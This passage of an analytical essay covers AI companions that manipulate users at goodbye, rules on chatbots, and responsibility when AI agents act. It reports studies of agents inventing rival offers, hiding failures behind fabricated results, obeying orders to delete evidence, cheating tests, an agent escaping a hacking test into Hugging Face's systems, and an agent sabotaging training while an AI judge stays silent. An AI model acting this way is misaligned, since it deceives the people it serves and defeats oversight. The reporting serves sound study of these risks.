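The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, didn't try to keep users from leaving, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. Some of the possessive replies may therefore have come from characters that users wrote to be possessive, rather than from a company's plan to keep people online. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced the replies.

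To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, which used a blander version of the neutral goodbye, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

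| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains of leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×", according to the paper, but from a very low baseline, since people sent hardly any messages after a neutral goodbye. If a user said goodnight every evening to an app that manipulated them 37% of the time, and each attempt worked as well as in the experiment, they would spend an extra 5 to 15 minutes a month in the app. Nobody has tested whether the effect would fade with repetition or grow as the user became attached.

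The reasons people stayed are more troubling than the time they lost. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely, as they might to a person. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening when Jessie refused to let them go. These people knew they were talking to an AI, but their politeness still helped keep them in the conversation.

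Customers' displeasure might discourage companies from using the cruder tactics, since people who read the begging or grabbing replies were much more inclined to quit. It would do little to discourage the hook, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people longest and put off no more of them than a neutral reply did. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A friend might say the same thing innocently, but the hook is deceptive if there is nothing more to say, and manipulative if the company has the chatbot hold something back until users try to leave.

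A rule that companions must let users leave when they say goodbye would prevent most of this, with almost no downside for users. Regulators could apply it without settling whether the companion has feelings, and would have no reason to relax it for more capable companions. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and to stop when the user asks to leave.

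### Conditions for an appropriate relationship

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out broader conditions for relationships between people and AI assistants. They call a relationship appropriate if it meets a few minimum requirements, and leave it to users to decide what else they want from it. They take four values from ethical thinking about human relationships:

- **Benefit:** the relationship shouldn't regularly do the user more harm than good, so developers should test for disturbing replies and bad advice before release.
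- **Flourishing:** it should leave the user room to develop, which constant agreement may prevent.
- **Autonomy:** developers should not design an assistant to create emotional dependence, and should test for dependence that they didn't intend.
- **Care:** developers whose products people come to depend on should attend to those people's needs, including when a service ends.

Design features such as having a companion say "I missed you" could encourage unhealthy dependence. A company could test for such effects before releasing a new personality by running a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues.

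Flourishing and autonomy can conflict. If Teresa only wants to grumble about her sister, an assistant meant to help her develop might challenge her, while one that followed her wishes would listen. Manzini and colleagues don't think everyone has to use an assistant for self-improvement, and they leave open how far it should put long-term interests ahead of immediate wants. Asking users which they prefer, and letting them change their minds, would deal with many ordinary cases.

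But Teresa's consent has to cover her use of the system as that use changes. Manzini and colleagues adopt an account on which valid consent requires the capacity to decide, freedom from other people's control and enough information. Teresa accepted the terms of service when she wanted help with delivery notes. Her acceptance is very little evidence that she agrees to a year of evening conversations designed to keep her coming back.

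As Manzini and colleagues acknowledge, standards borrowed from human relationships fit poorly when people choose an AI because it isn't like a person. But people need more protection with a chatbot than with a friend, because a friend who treats them badly has to face their anger and may lose their trust. A chatbot faces no such consequences, so any sanction has to fall on the company.

### Changing or withdrawing a companion

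A company's power over users is clearest when it changes or closes the service. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a place on an assistance programme because an AI already helps them get around. If the developer then withdraws the AI, that person is worse off than if they had never used it. Manzini and colleagues think emotional needs can create similar duties for developers, and cite the distress of Replika's users when the company removed some features in early 2023.

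OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is a harder case. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after many protested. In late January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. An update in April 2025 had made the same model's responses flattering. A duty to keep a model available for as long as anyone is attached to it would give the most protection to the most habit-forming products.

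A provider therefore mainly owes its users a decent ending. It should announce the date early enough for users to make other arrangements, let them keep their conversations, and tell them plainly what will change. A sudden removal, like the one in August 2025, gives people no chance to prepare. Two weeks' notice is better, but short for somebody who has talked to the same model every night for a year. Many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues took extra time to say goodbye, so users would probably value a farewell period, which would cost the company little.

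A provider owes users more if it encouraged their attachment. Replika's makers sold a companion, while OpenAI sold a general assistant that some people used as one. Still, once a company knows that many users depend on its product for companionship, it can't treat a change of personality as a routine update. China's draft rules would require providers to give notice before withdrawing features of human-like services. If a model is dangerous, a company may have to act at once, and then it owes people an explanation and somewhere to turn for help.

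### Notices and reminders

American lawmakers have so far relied heavily on requiring chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. California's *SB 243*, signed in October 2025, requires operators to give clear notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a "reasonable person" would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting starts in July 2027.

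The notice corrects only the false belief that the user is talking to a person, and it applies only where people are likely to believe this. It may never apply on a well-known companion app, where everyone knows they are talking to an AI. A California Legislature analysis of *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) gives the bill's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the goodbye experiments, whose participants knew that Jessie was an AI, suggest that disclosure does little about manipulation.

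Other rules require repeated reminders. According to *New Laws 2026*, a California operator that knows a user is a minor must send one every three hours. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to all users at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Few people would see the three-hour reminders, since even the heavy users in Sahandi and Banks's data averaged less than an hour a day.

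The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. Their opinion paper of February 2026, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, says that reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else will listen may not want to be reminded, during a painful conversation, that it isn't a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality.

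The claim that reminders are ineffective is better supported, and it fits what Cheng and colleagues found when they labelled advice as coming from an AI. The claim that reminders do harm is plausible but untested. One young person's last message can't show that a reminder contributed to the death, or that reminders generally make such wishes stronger. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves think the risk depends on the conversation, and they call for research on how and when to deliver reminders.

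These objections don't apply to a single notice at the start, which reaches people before they have confided anything and helps anyone who is unsure whether they are talking to a person. A suggestion to take a break is also different from a statement that the chatbot isn't human. China's draft rules would require a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use, which might help someone who has lost track of time without telling them anything painful about their companion. It would be easy to test the two messages against each other.

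### Bans for minors and for adults

Several American bills would go further and ban AI companions for minors. The federal GUARD Act would bar companies from offering them to anyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, sending it to the full Senate. The committee had dropped a requirement for a reminder every 30 minutes but kept one for a notice at the start of each conversation. In June 2026, New York legislators gave final passage to a similar ban, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). It still needed the governor's signature.

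Lawsuits by bereaved parents have done much to drive these bills. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, an opinion article, summarises two of them. The family of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14, alleges that a Character.AI chatbot drew him into a sexual attachment and dismissed his references to suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT took the place of his family and friends and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from them. These are claims made in litigation and can't show how often such things happen, but no company should allow the conduct they describe, whatever the user's age.

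There is little support for a general ban on companion systems for adults. The trials found small or undetectable average effects on adults' loneliness and health. Some people get real comfort from companions, and adults are normally entitled to choose company that others think is bad for them. Rare but serious harms are a reason for crisis protocols and rules about what companions may do, which would protect adults without taking their companions away.

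There is even less direct evidence about effects on minors, and De Freitas and colleagues also left adolescents to future research. The better argument for a ban starts from consent. A 13-year-old is less able than Teresa to judge what a year of nightly conversations might do to her, or to notice that an app is manipulating her feelings, and she is still learning how to make friends. When the possible harm is grave and the person can't properly consent to the risk, lawmakers can reasonably act on weaker evidence than they would need for adults.

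That supports special protection for minors more clearly than it supports a complete ban. Age checks also burden adults, who may have to show a government ID or have a bank or app store confirm their age. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act but had concerns about the security of this data. A ban might also deprive a lonely teenager of a companion that helps, and nobody has measured how often companions do help.

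A ban on companion chatbots also has to define them. The GUARD Act covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), SB 243 covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service. A definition based on design might leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, the chatbot at issue in the Raine lawsuit. One based on capability could cover almost any good chatbot, including one a pupil uses for homework, and a ban that broad would be hard to justify.

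Rules about conduct largely avoid this problem. A bill from Senators Kim and Husted, reported in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. Such rules could apply to a homework assistant as well as to a companion app. Lawmakers could also ban chatbots from trying to keep users from ending a conversation, and they would have no good reason to limit that ban to children.

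## Delegating tasks and keeping responsibility

When a chatbot only talks, its user bears most of the consequences. An AI agent that acts for its user can also harm people who never chose to deal with it. Suppose Teresa wants to go to a plant fair and tells her agent to book a hotel room, pay for it with the nursery's card, and negotiate the best price it can with a grower for 5,000 seedlings. The agent books a room she can't cancel. It also falsely tells the grower that a rival has offered a lower price, and the grower lowers her price.

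### What the user hands over

Teresa has handed over the work and the power to spend her money and make agreements in her name. She has also handed over some discretion, since she didn't say which hotel to choose or how to bargain. But the booking and the purchase are still hers. The hotel will charge her, and if the grower discovers the lie, she will complain to Teresa.

Teresa's instructions didn't rule out the room or the lie, though she would have refused both if asked. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, calls this "delegation regret", where the agent's output may be correct but the agent has done more than the user meant to authorise. Students seemed to withdraw their trust when an action was irreversible and visible to other people, and high stakes alone did not explain this.

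A human assistant who knew Teresa would probably have checked with her first. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", borrowed from research on organisations, for the range of orders a person carries out without thinking them over. They argue that in current AI systems this zone includes any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. They want agents to stop and ask when an order is permissible but ambiguous, such as "the best price you can get".

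### The responsibility gap

The argument that learning machines create responsibility gaps has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a machine learns, neither its makers nor its users have enough foresight or control.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

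The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary products, where instructions for use divide responsibility between maker and user. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become short on average, but couldn't have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and a person can't always supervise it, because it may act too fast or have information that the supervisor lacks.

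*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, without malfunctioning. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they cannot control what the aircraft learns, just as parents cannot control grown children. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. It is hard to see what would count as punishing the aircraft. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

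Today's agents fit the second step less neatly than Matthias's lift does. Most language models stop learning before release, although they may store notes about a user. Developers can therefore test the same model that will negotiate for Teresa. But they can't test every negotiation, and Matthias's point that nobody can simply read off what a neural network has learned still largely holds. Developers know roughly how often and in what ways their agent fails, but not when it will fail next.

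### Answering for a risk

That limited knowledge may be enough for responsibility. Say that Teresa's agent places 300 orders a year and gets one in a hundred badly wrong. She can't tell which order will fail, but the chance that at least one will is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Teresa can't reasonably say in December that nobody foresaw it. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help because they guarantee nothing about the particular case. That is true of any single order, but Teresa decided to use the agent for all 300, and the statistic is directly relevant to that decision.

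Sparrow considers a similar reply, which compares a commander who uses a "smart" weapon to one who fires long-range artillery, accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. He objects that this treats the smart weapon as merely inaccurate, although it chooses its own targets. He adds, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), that commanders would sometimes be "entirely responsible" for actions over which they had no control. But the reply doesn't require anyone to be entirely responsible. Teresa can be responsible for taking the risk without being responsible for the lie as if she had told it herself. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew and what precautions she took.

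An incident in July 2026 shows how much human decisions can contribute to an act that nobody ordered. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an agent escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, without a person directing each one. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI made these decisions and needs to explain them, even if nobody foresaw the route the agent took.

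Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by placing the weapon within the military chain of command, where many people already bear part of the responsibility for what happens. This is realistic, since an officer who approves a weapon without adequate tests has done something wrong even if a colleague sends it into battle. But if the programmers, buyers and commander all took reasonable care, there is no blame to divide among them.

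In such cases a gap remains, though it may be tolerable. Matthias gives an example that involves no learning. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the cost, as it does with many accidents through taxes and insurance. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

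Someone may owe the injured person compensation or an explanation, or deserve blame, but any one of these can apply without the others. If Teresa's agent unforeseeably orders ten times too many seedlings, the supplier needs compensation and perhaps an explanation, but doesn't need anyone to blame. A law that made the user or the provider pay regardless of fault would meet the supplier's main claim. But Sparrow thinks the families of the soldiers in his example are entitled to know who killed their relatives and for what reasons, which compensation can't provide.

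### The person nearest the accident

Pressure to find somebody responsible can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that companies could put human experts into chains of delegation just to absorb liability.

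If a clerk at a chain of garden centres has to approve 400 purchases by AI agents in an eight-hour shift, there are 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the clerk can check only 96 and has to approve the other 304 without one. When a ruinous order gets through, the company can truthfully say that a person approved it. But the staffing decision made the error likely, and the clerk didn't make that decision.

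Sparrow's paper describes an earlier version of the problem. He expected that requiring human approval would avoid the responsibility gap until the speed of battle and weak communication links made that requirement a handicap. Even before then, a fighter pilot might have to decide whether to shoot based on icons a computer uses to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot would make the final decision, but would have to rely on the computer's classification without time to check it.

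Adding approvals can make this worse. People who receive constant requests start approving them by habit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest letting low-risk steps pass and requiring the overseer to justify a decision only where the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. This would help the clerk only if the company also gave them time to write the justification. A fair test for any such role is whether the person could realistically have refused approval.

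### Meaningful human control

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

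Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system constantly. One can test for tracking by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Suppose Teresa tells the agent that she may have to stay at home because her sister is ill. An agent that tracks her reasons would look for a room she can cancel. If it still books the cheapest room, it is following an instruction without regard to its purpose.

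The negotiation is a harder case. Teresa wants a low price, but she also doesn't want to cheat a grower she has known for years, and the agent responded only to the first reason. If she had been happy for it to lie, its behaviour would have matched her wishes. But the condition concerns relevant moral reasons, which include the grower's claim not to be deceived, so an agent can do everything its user wants and still not meet the condition.

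Payment is the easiest of the three tasks to keep under control. Teresa understands a spending limit and knows she is responsible for anything below it, so a payment within the limit traces to her even if she is asleep when it happens. The agent's lie about a rival offer may not trace to her, because she doesn't know that agents sometimes invent such offers. If the developer knew this from tests, the lie traces to the developer, who should have prevented it or warned her. If nobody tested for it, the agent was acting without meaningful human control, even if Teresa repeatedly clicked "approve".

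Tracing also depends on accurate records. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on 11 language models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched sources of information. The agents typically hid the difficulty by guessing a result, using a different source or making up a file. Telling them not to do this helped only a little. If the hotel's website were down, such an agent might report a booking that didn't exist. Teresa can't answer for what her agent did if its report is false, so she needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a confirmation from the hotel.

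### Asking a machine to cheat

So far, only Teresa's agent has been dishonest. People can also use vague instructions to get a dishonest result without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

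In the basic task, participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on up to six. Honest reporting would pay 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would pay 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them. In the second, 801 people did the same task, but those with access to a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The two experiments gave very similar results.

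| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | People who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, given a number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people cheat without seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to write "report a six when you roll a two". But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave exact rules had to spell out the lie and still cheated more than those who reported for themselves, a result the researchers hadn't expected. Some people may feel less responsible for a false report when they don't make it themselves.

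The figure for the dial needs some care because the dial had seven settings. If only full accuracy counted as honest, people who chose at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But their choices don't look random, since between a third and a half of those who cheated did so as much as they could, and chance would predict a sixth. The dial's labels may also have led people to think profit was a legitimate aim, although the result held when the researchers reworded them.

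Most people now instruct agents in words. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions, by the writers' own account, asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with exact rules. Participants asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. In a second game, people earned money, reported their income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). The experiments therefore give little evidence that people make more dishonest requests of a machine than of another person, but they do show that people cheat more through a machine than when they do the task themselves, especially when they only have to name a goal.

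Teresa asked in words for the best price the agent could get, but her request works like the dial. She might not have thought about lies. Another buyer could write the same sentence hoping the agent would lie, and nobody reading it could tell the two buyers apart.

That buyer may still be blamed. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged an unfair split of money even less acceptable when a machine made it on somebody's behalf than when a person did. Delegation may ease the conscience of the person who benefits, but it doesn't seem to make the other party more willing to accept the unfairness.

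### Whether the delegate obeys

A dishonest request does harm only if the agent carries it out. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to GPT-4. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, but they differed when the writer wanted them to cheat as much as possible.

| Fully dishonest instructions carried out | People | GPT-4 |
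|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The wording of the requests doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers gave machines the instructions meant for people, and gave people the instructions meant for machines, the machines still mostly complied and many people still refused. Other models behaved like GPT-4. In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%.

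The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when they attached it to the user's own message. Teresa can apply this by adding "don't tell the grower anything untrue" to her request. Bans are less useful against people who want the AI to lie, because a company would have to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

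All four models are now old, and later tests have had mixed results. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring messages at an invented bank and told them to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then ordered the model to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, and across all 16 models the order was obeyed in 105 of 160 runs. The other four models never obeyed, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time.

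Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the four, and it had carried out nearly all the dishonest instructions about die rolls. A model that refuses to cover up violence may therefore still help with petty cheating, and Teresa's invented rival offer is more like the cheating. Rivasseau used only one scenario, with instructions that strongly encouraged obedience. The models may also have realised they were being tested.

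In an experiment on investment advice, by contrast, models did better than people. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, had seven models and 1,201 people advise investors, some of whom were already keen on a fraudulent scheme. People endorsed the frauds 13 to 14% of the time, while the models never did in their first answer. But the fraud in this experiment would have hurt the user, whereas cheating in the die-roll and tax games benefited the user at someone else's expense. A model trained to be helpful could protect users from fraud and still help them cheat others.

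The most recent models differ sharply in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, usually without clearly explaining the conflict. Yet when the researchers had earlier described 200 dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked what it would do, it never chose the shortcut. Asking an agent whether it would lie to the grower is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will.

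Nobody had ordered these agents to cheat, so the results don't show how current models would respond to the instructions in Köbis's experiments. But they are evidence against the idea that machines are bound to comply because they have no conscience. Whether an agent refuses seems to depend a good deal on how its developer trained it, which is another reason to attribute some of its conduct to the developer.

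### A delegate with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that training can't remove one difference between an AI agent and a human delegate. An employee who falsifies a record knows that it could end their career. Engineers can retrain an agent or shut it down, but it has no career or reputation to protect, so the prospect of a penalty can't restrain it when it acts. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this "accountability asymmetry".

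One answer is that autopilots have no careers to lose either, and the law deals with them by holding companies liable. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but replies that liability comes after the harm and something else has to stop the agent beforehand. The company's fear of a lawsuit protects the grower only if it leads the company to install a check that catches the lie before the agent sends it.

Köbis's experiments suggest that fear of consequences is only part of what restrains people. The human agents who refused to cheat gave up a bonus, even though complying would not have put their jobs at risk. They were probably acting on conscience, or at least on a wish not to see themselves as dishonest. If some models also refuse reliably, that may partly make up for their having nothing to lose. DeBardeleben accepts that training models to refuse matters, but wants protection for when it fails.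 He also advises against giving AI agents a fear of punishment, since an agent that wanted to survive might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. One component might draft an order, another review it with different information, and a third carry it out with limited permissions. A second model isn't automatically an independent check. He describes an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work didn't report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

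Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, have a more elaborate plan for a world in which agents hire other agents. Suppose Teresa's agent passes the hotel booking to a travel agent program, which passes the payment to another. If each handover preserves what she wanted 98% of the time, independently of the others, five handovers preserve it about 90% of the time. Their plan would limit the damage in several ways:

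- An agent breaks a job down until somebody can verify each part, and only then hands the parts over.
- It passes on only the permissions that a part requires, so the payment program could pay one hotel once.
- Each agent checks the work of the one it hired and signs a record of the result.
- At certain points, which the plan calls "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority.

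The last of these is the most useful for closing responsibility gaps, because it would stop a chain from growing until nobody could say who had agreed to what. But an agent that owns nothing can't pay, so "accepting liability" has to mean that the company running it will pay, and the contract should name that company. In the plan, Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to behave well because a bad reputation would lose them future work, but if DeBardeleben is right, that incentive too works on the agents' owners rather than the agents.

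Verification also has limits. A program can confirm that a hotel has taken a payment, but it can't easily confirm that Teresa's agent bargained decently. Both proposed designs still need testing, and both add cost and delay that a small task may not justify. Both put the strictest controls on actions that nobody can undo, as the students in *Assistant or Actor?* also wanted.

For Teresa, the agent could compare hotels and draft offers freely, but would ask before making a payment she can't recover or stating a fact to anyone outside the nursery. Whether she owes it to her sister to write to her personally is a separate question. Teresa would then see two or three requests for the whole trip, few enough to read properly. The grower did not agree to any of these arrangements, so she needs to know that she is dealing with an agent, whom it acts for, and how to get a copy of what it told her.

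## Acts a person owes to others in person

If Teresa's agent wrote and sent an apology to her sister, many people would say that Teresa hadn't really apologised, even if the message was kinder than one she would have written herself. They would feel much the same about wedding vows or condolences that a machine had written. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, tries to explain what is missing.

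### Duties that nobody else can carry out

Battisti imagines Jamie, who is quarrelling by text message with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it produces and sends them on. They express what Jamie intends, better than Jamie could have put it, and the couple make peace. Battisti thinks Jamie has still wronged Kia. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in close relationships owe each other some acts whose value depends on who performs them, and not only on the result.
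2. Performing such an act means going through the thinking and feeling that produce it.
3. Someone who sends an apology that a chatbot composed has skipped much of that thinking and feeling.
4. So sending it doesn't fulfil the duty to apologise, however good the text is.

He calls such duties authenticity-based obligations and contrasts them with outcome-based ones. A man who has agreed to mow the lawn can pay a gardener to do it, and his partner may be glad of the neater lawn. If her sister has died and he pays a psychologist to console her in his place, he has failed her, even if the psychologist is better at it. Which duties are of which kind varies between couples, depending on what the partners can reasonably expect of each other.

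Authenticity usually means being true to oneself. Battisti objects that nobody else can see a person's "true self", so others can hardly demand that she live up to it. He proposes "second-person authenticity", which the other party can judge. It requires, first, that the person go through the thinking and feeling behind the act herself and, second, that the act fit the character she has shown in the relationship. Jamie fails the second requirement because Jamie couldn't have written those messages. If ChatGPT had learned to copy Jamie's style from years of old messages, Jamie would still fail the first.

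The second condition is weaker. A man who has never apologised acts out of character when he finally does, and his wife may value the apology all the more. Battisti allows for personal growth, and would probably count the apology as authentic if the man's own reasons led him to change. But then the man's thinking makes the apology his, which the first condition already covers.

### Cards, ghostwriters and people who need help with words

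*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which people imagined sending heartfelt messages to loved ones. They felt guiltier if AI had written the message than if they had written it themselves. Preprinted greeting cards caused no guilt, because everyone knows the sender only chose the card. Battisti could add that a birthday calls for remembering it and choosing a card, and the sender has done both. A bereavement calls for more, so a man who sends his grieving sister a printed verse and a signature may have let her down, even though he hasn't deceived her.

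Having a friend secretly write the message caused as much guilt as having AI write it, so the objection isn't specific to machines. *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* (Weirich, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from a letter that Vanderbilt University sent its students after a shooting at another university. Administrators had used ChatGPT to write it and apologised when people objected. Weirich thinks students might have been just as disappointed by a hired freelancer, since in either case the writer isn't part of the relationship.

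A survey of 114 Americans by Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, supports this. Participants rated things friends do for each other, such as giving advice or writing a birthday card. They disapproved about equally of a friend who got help from people online (3.78 on a seven-point scale) and one who used AI (4.02), and the two ratings were closely correlated (0.81).

Writing the words oneself isn't always enough either. Weirich imagines someone who sends a new partner the love letter he wrote to his previous partner. He may have laboured over the letter, but he wasn't thinking of the new partner when he wrote it.

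People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may know what they want to say but be unable to find the words. For *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), Mao, Lee and colleagues worked with 11 people with aphasia on AI communication aids. One participant compared the search for words to a marathon and said he wanted to say more than "I am good". Another kept repeating "grad" until somebody asked whether she meant "graduation".

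Suppose this woman wants to apologise, and an AI system offers her whole sentences to accept or refuse. She couldn't have written them alone, which is one of Battisti's reasons for saying that Jamie's messages weren't really Jamie's. But if she knows what she is sorry for and picks the sentence that says it, the apology is surely hers. Battisti accepts help with grammar and translation, and he should probably accept this too. The system must keep to her meaning, though. If it expands "sorry, shout, kitchen" into three paragraphs about childhood rivalry, she will be sending reasons she never had.

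Even when the sender edits it, a chatbot's draft can either help the sender think or replace that thinking. Suppose a chatbot drafts a message in which Teresa apologises for making her sister feel ignored. Reading it, Teresa realises that her sister was upset about being shouted at in front of her children, and she rewrites the message around that. If she had only added her sister's nickname, she would have sent the apology without having to think about what had upset her sister. The number of words she changes matters less than whether she could say exactly what she was sorry for if her sister rang and asked. The woman with aphasia could pass this test too, perhaps with a few words and a photograph.

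Battisti likewise does not object to a chatbot that asks Jamie questions before the conversation with Kia. People who get such help may even stop needing it. Some participants in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) who had found AI useful in their relationships later used it less because they had learned to express themselves without it.

### Effort, attention and concealment

Battisti doesn't think laziness explains what Jamie did wrong. Some people apologise well with very little effort, and Jamie may have worked hard on the prompts. Jamie may also have used ChatGPT out of commitment to Kia, for fear of putting things badly.

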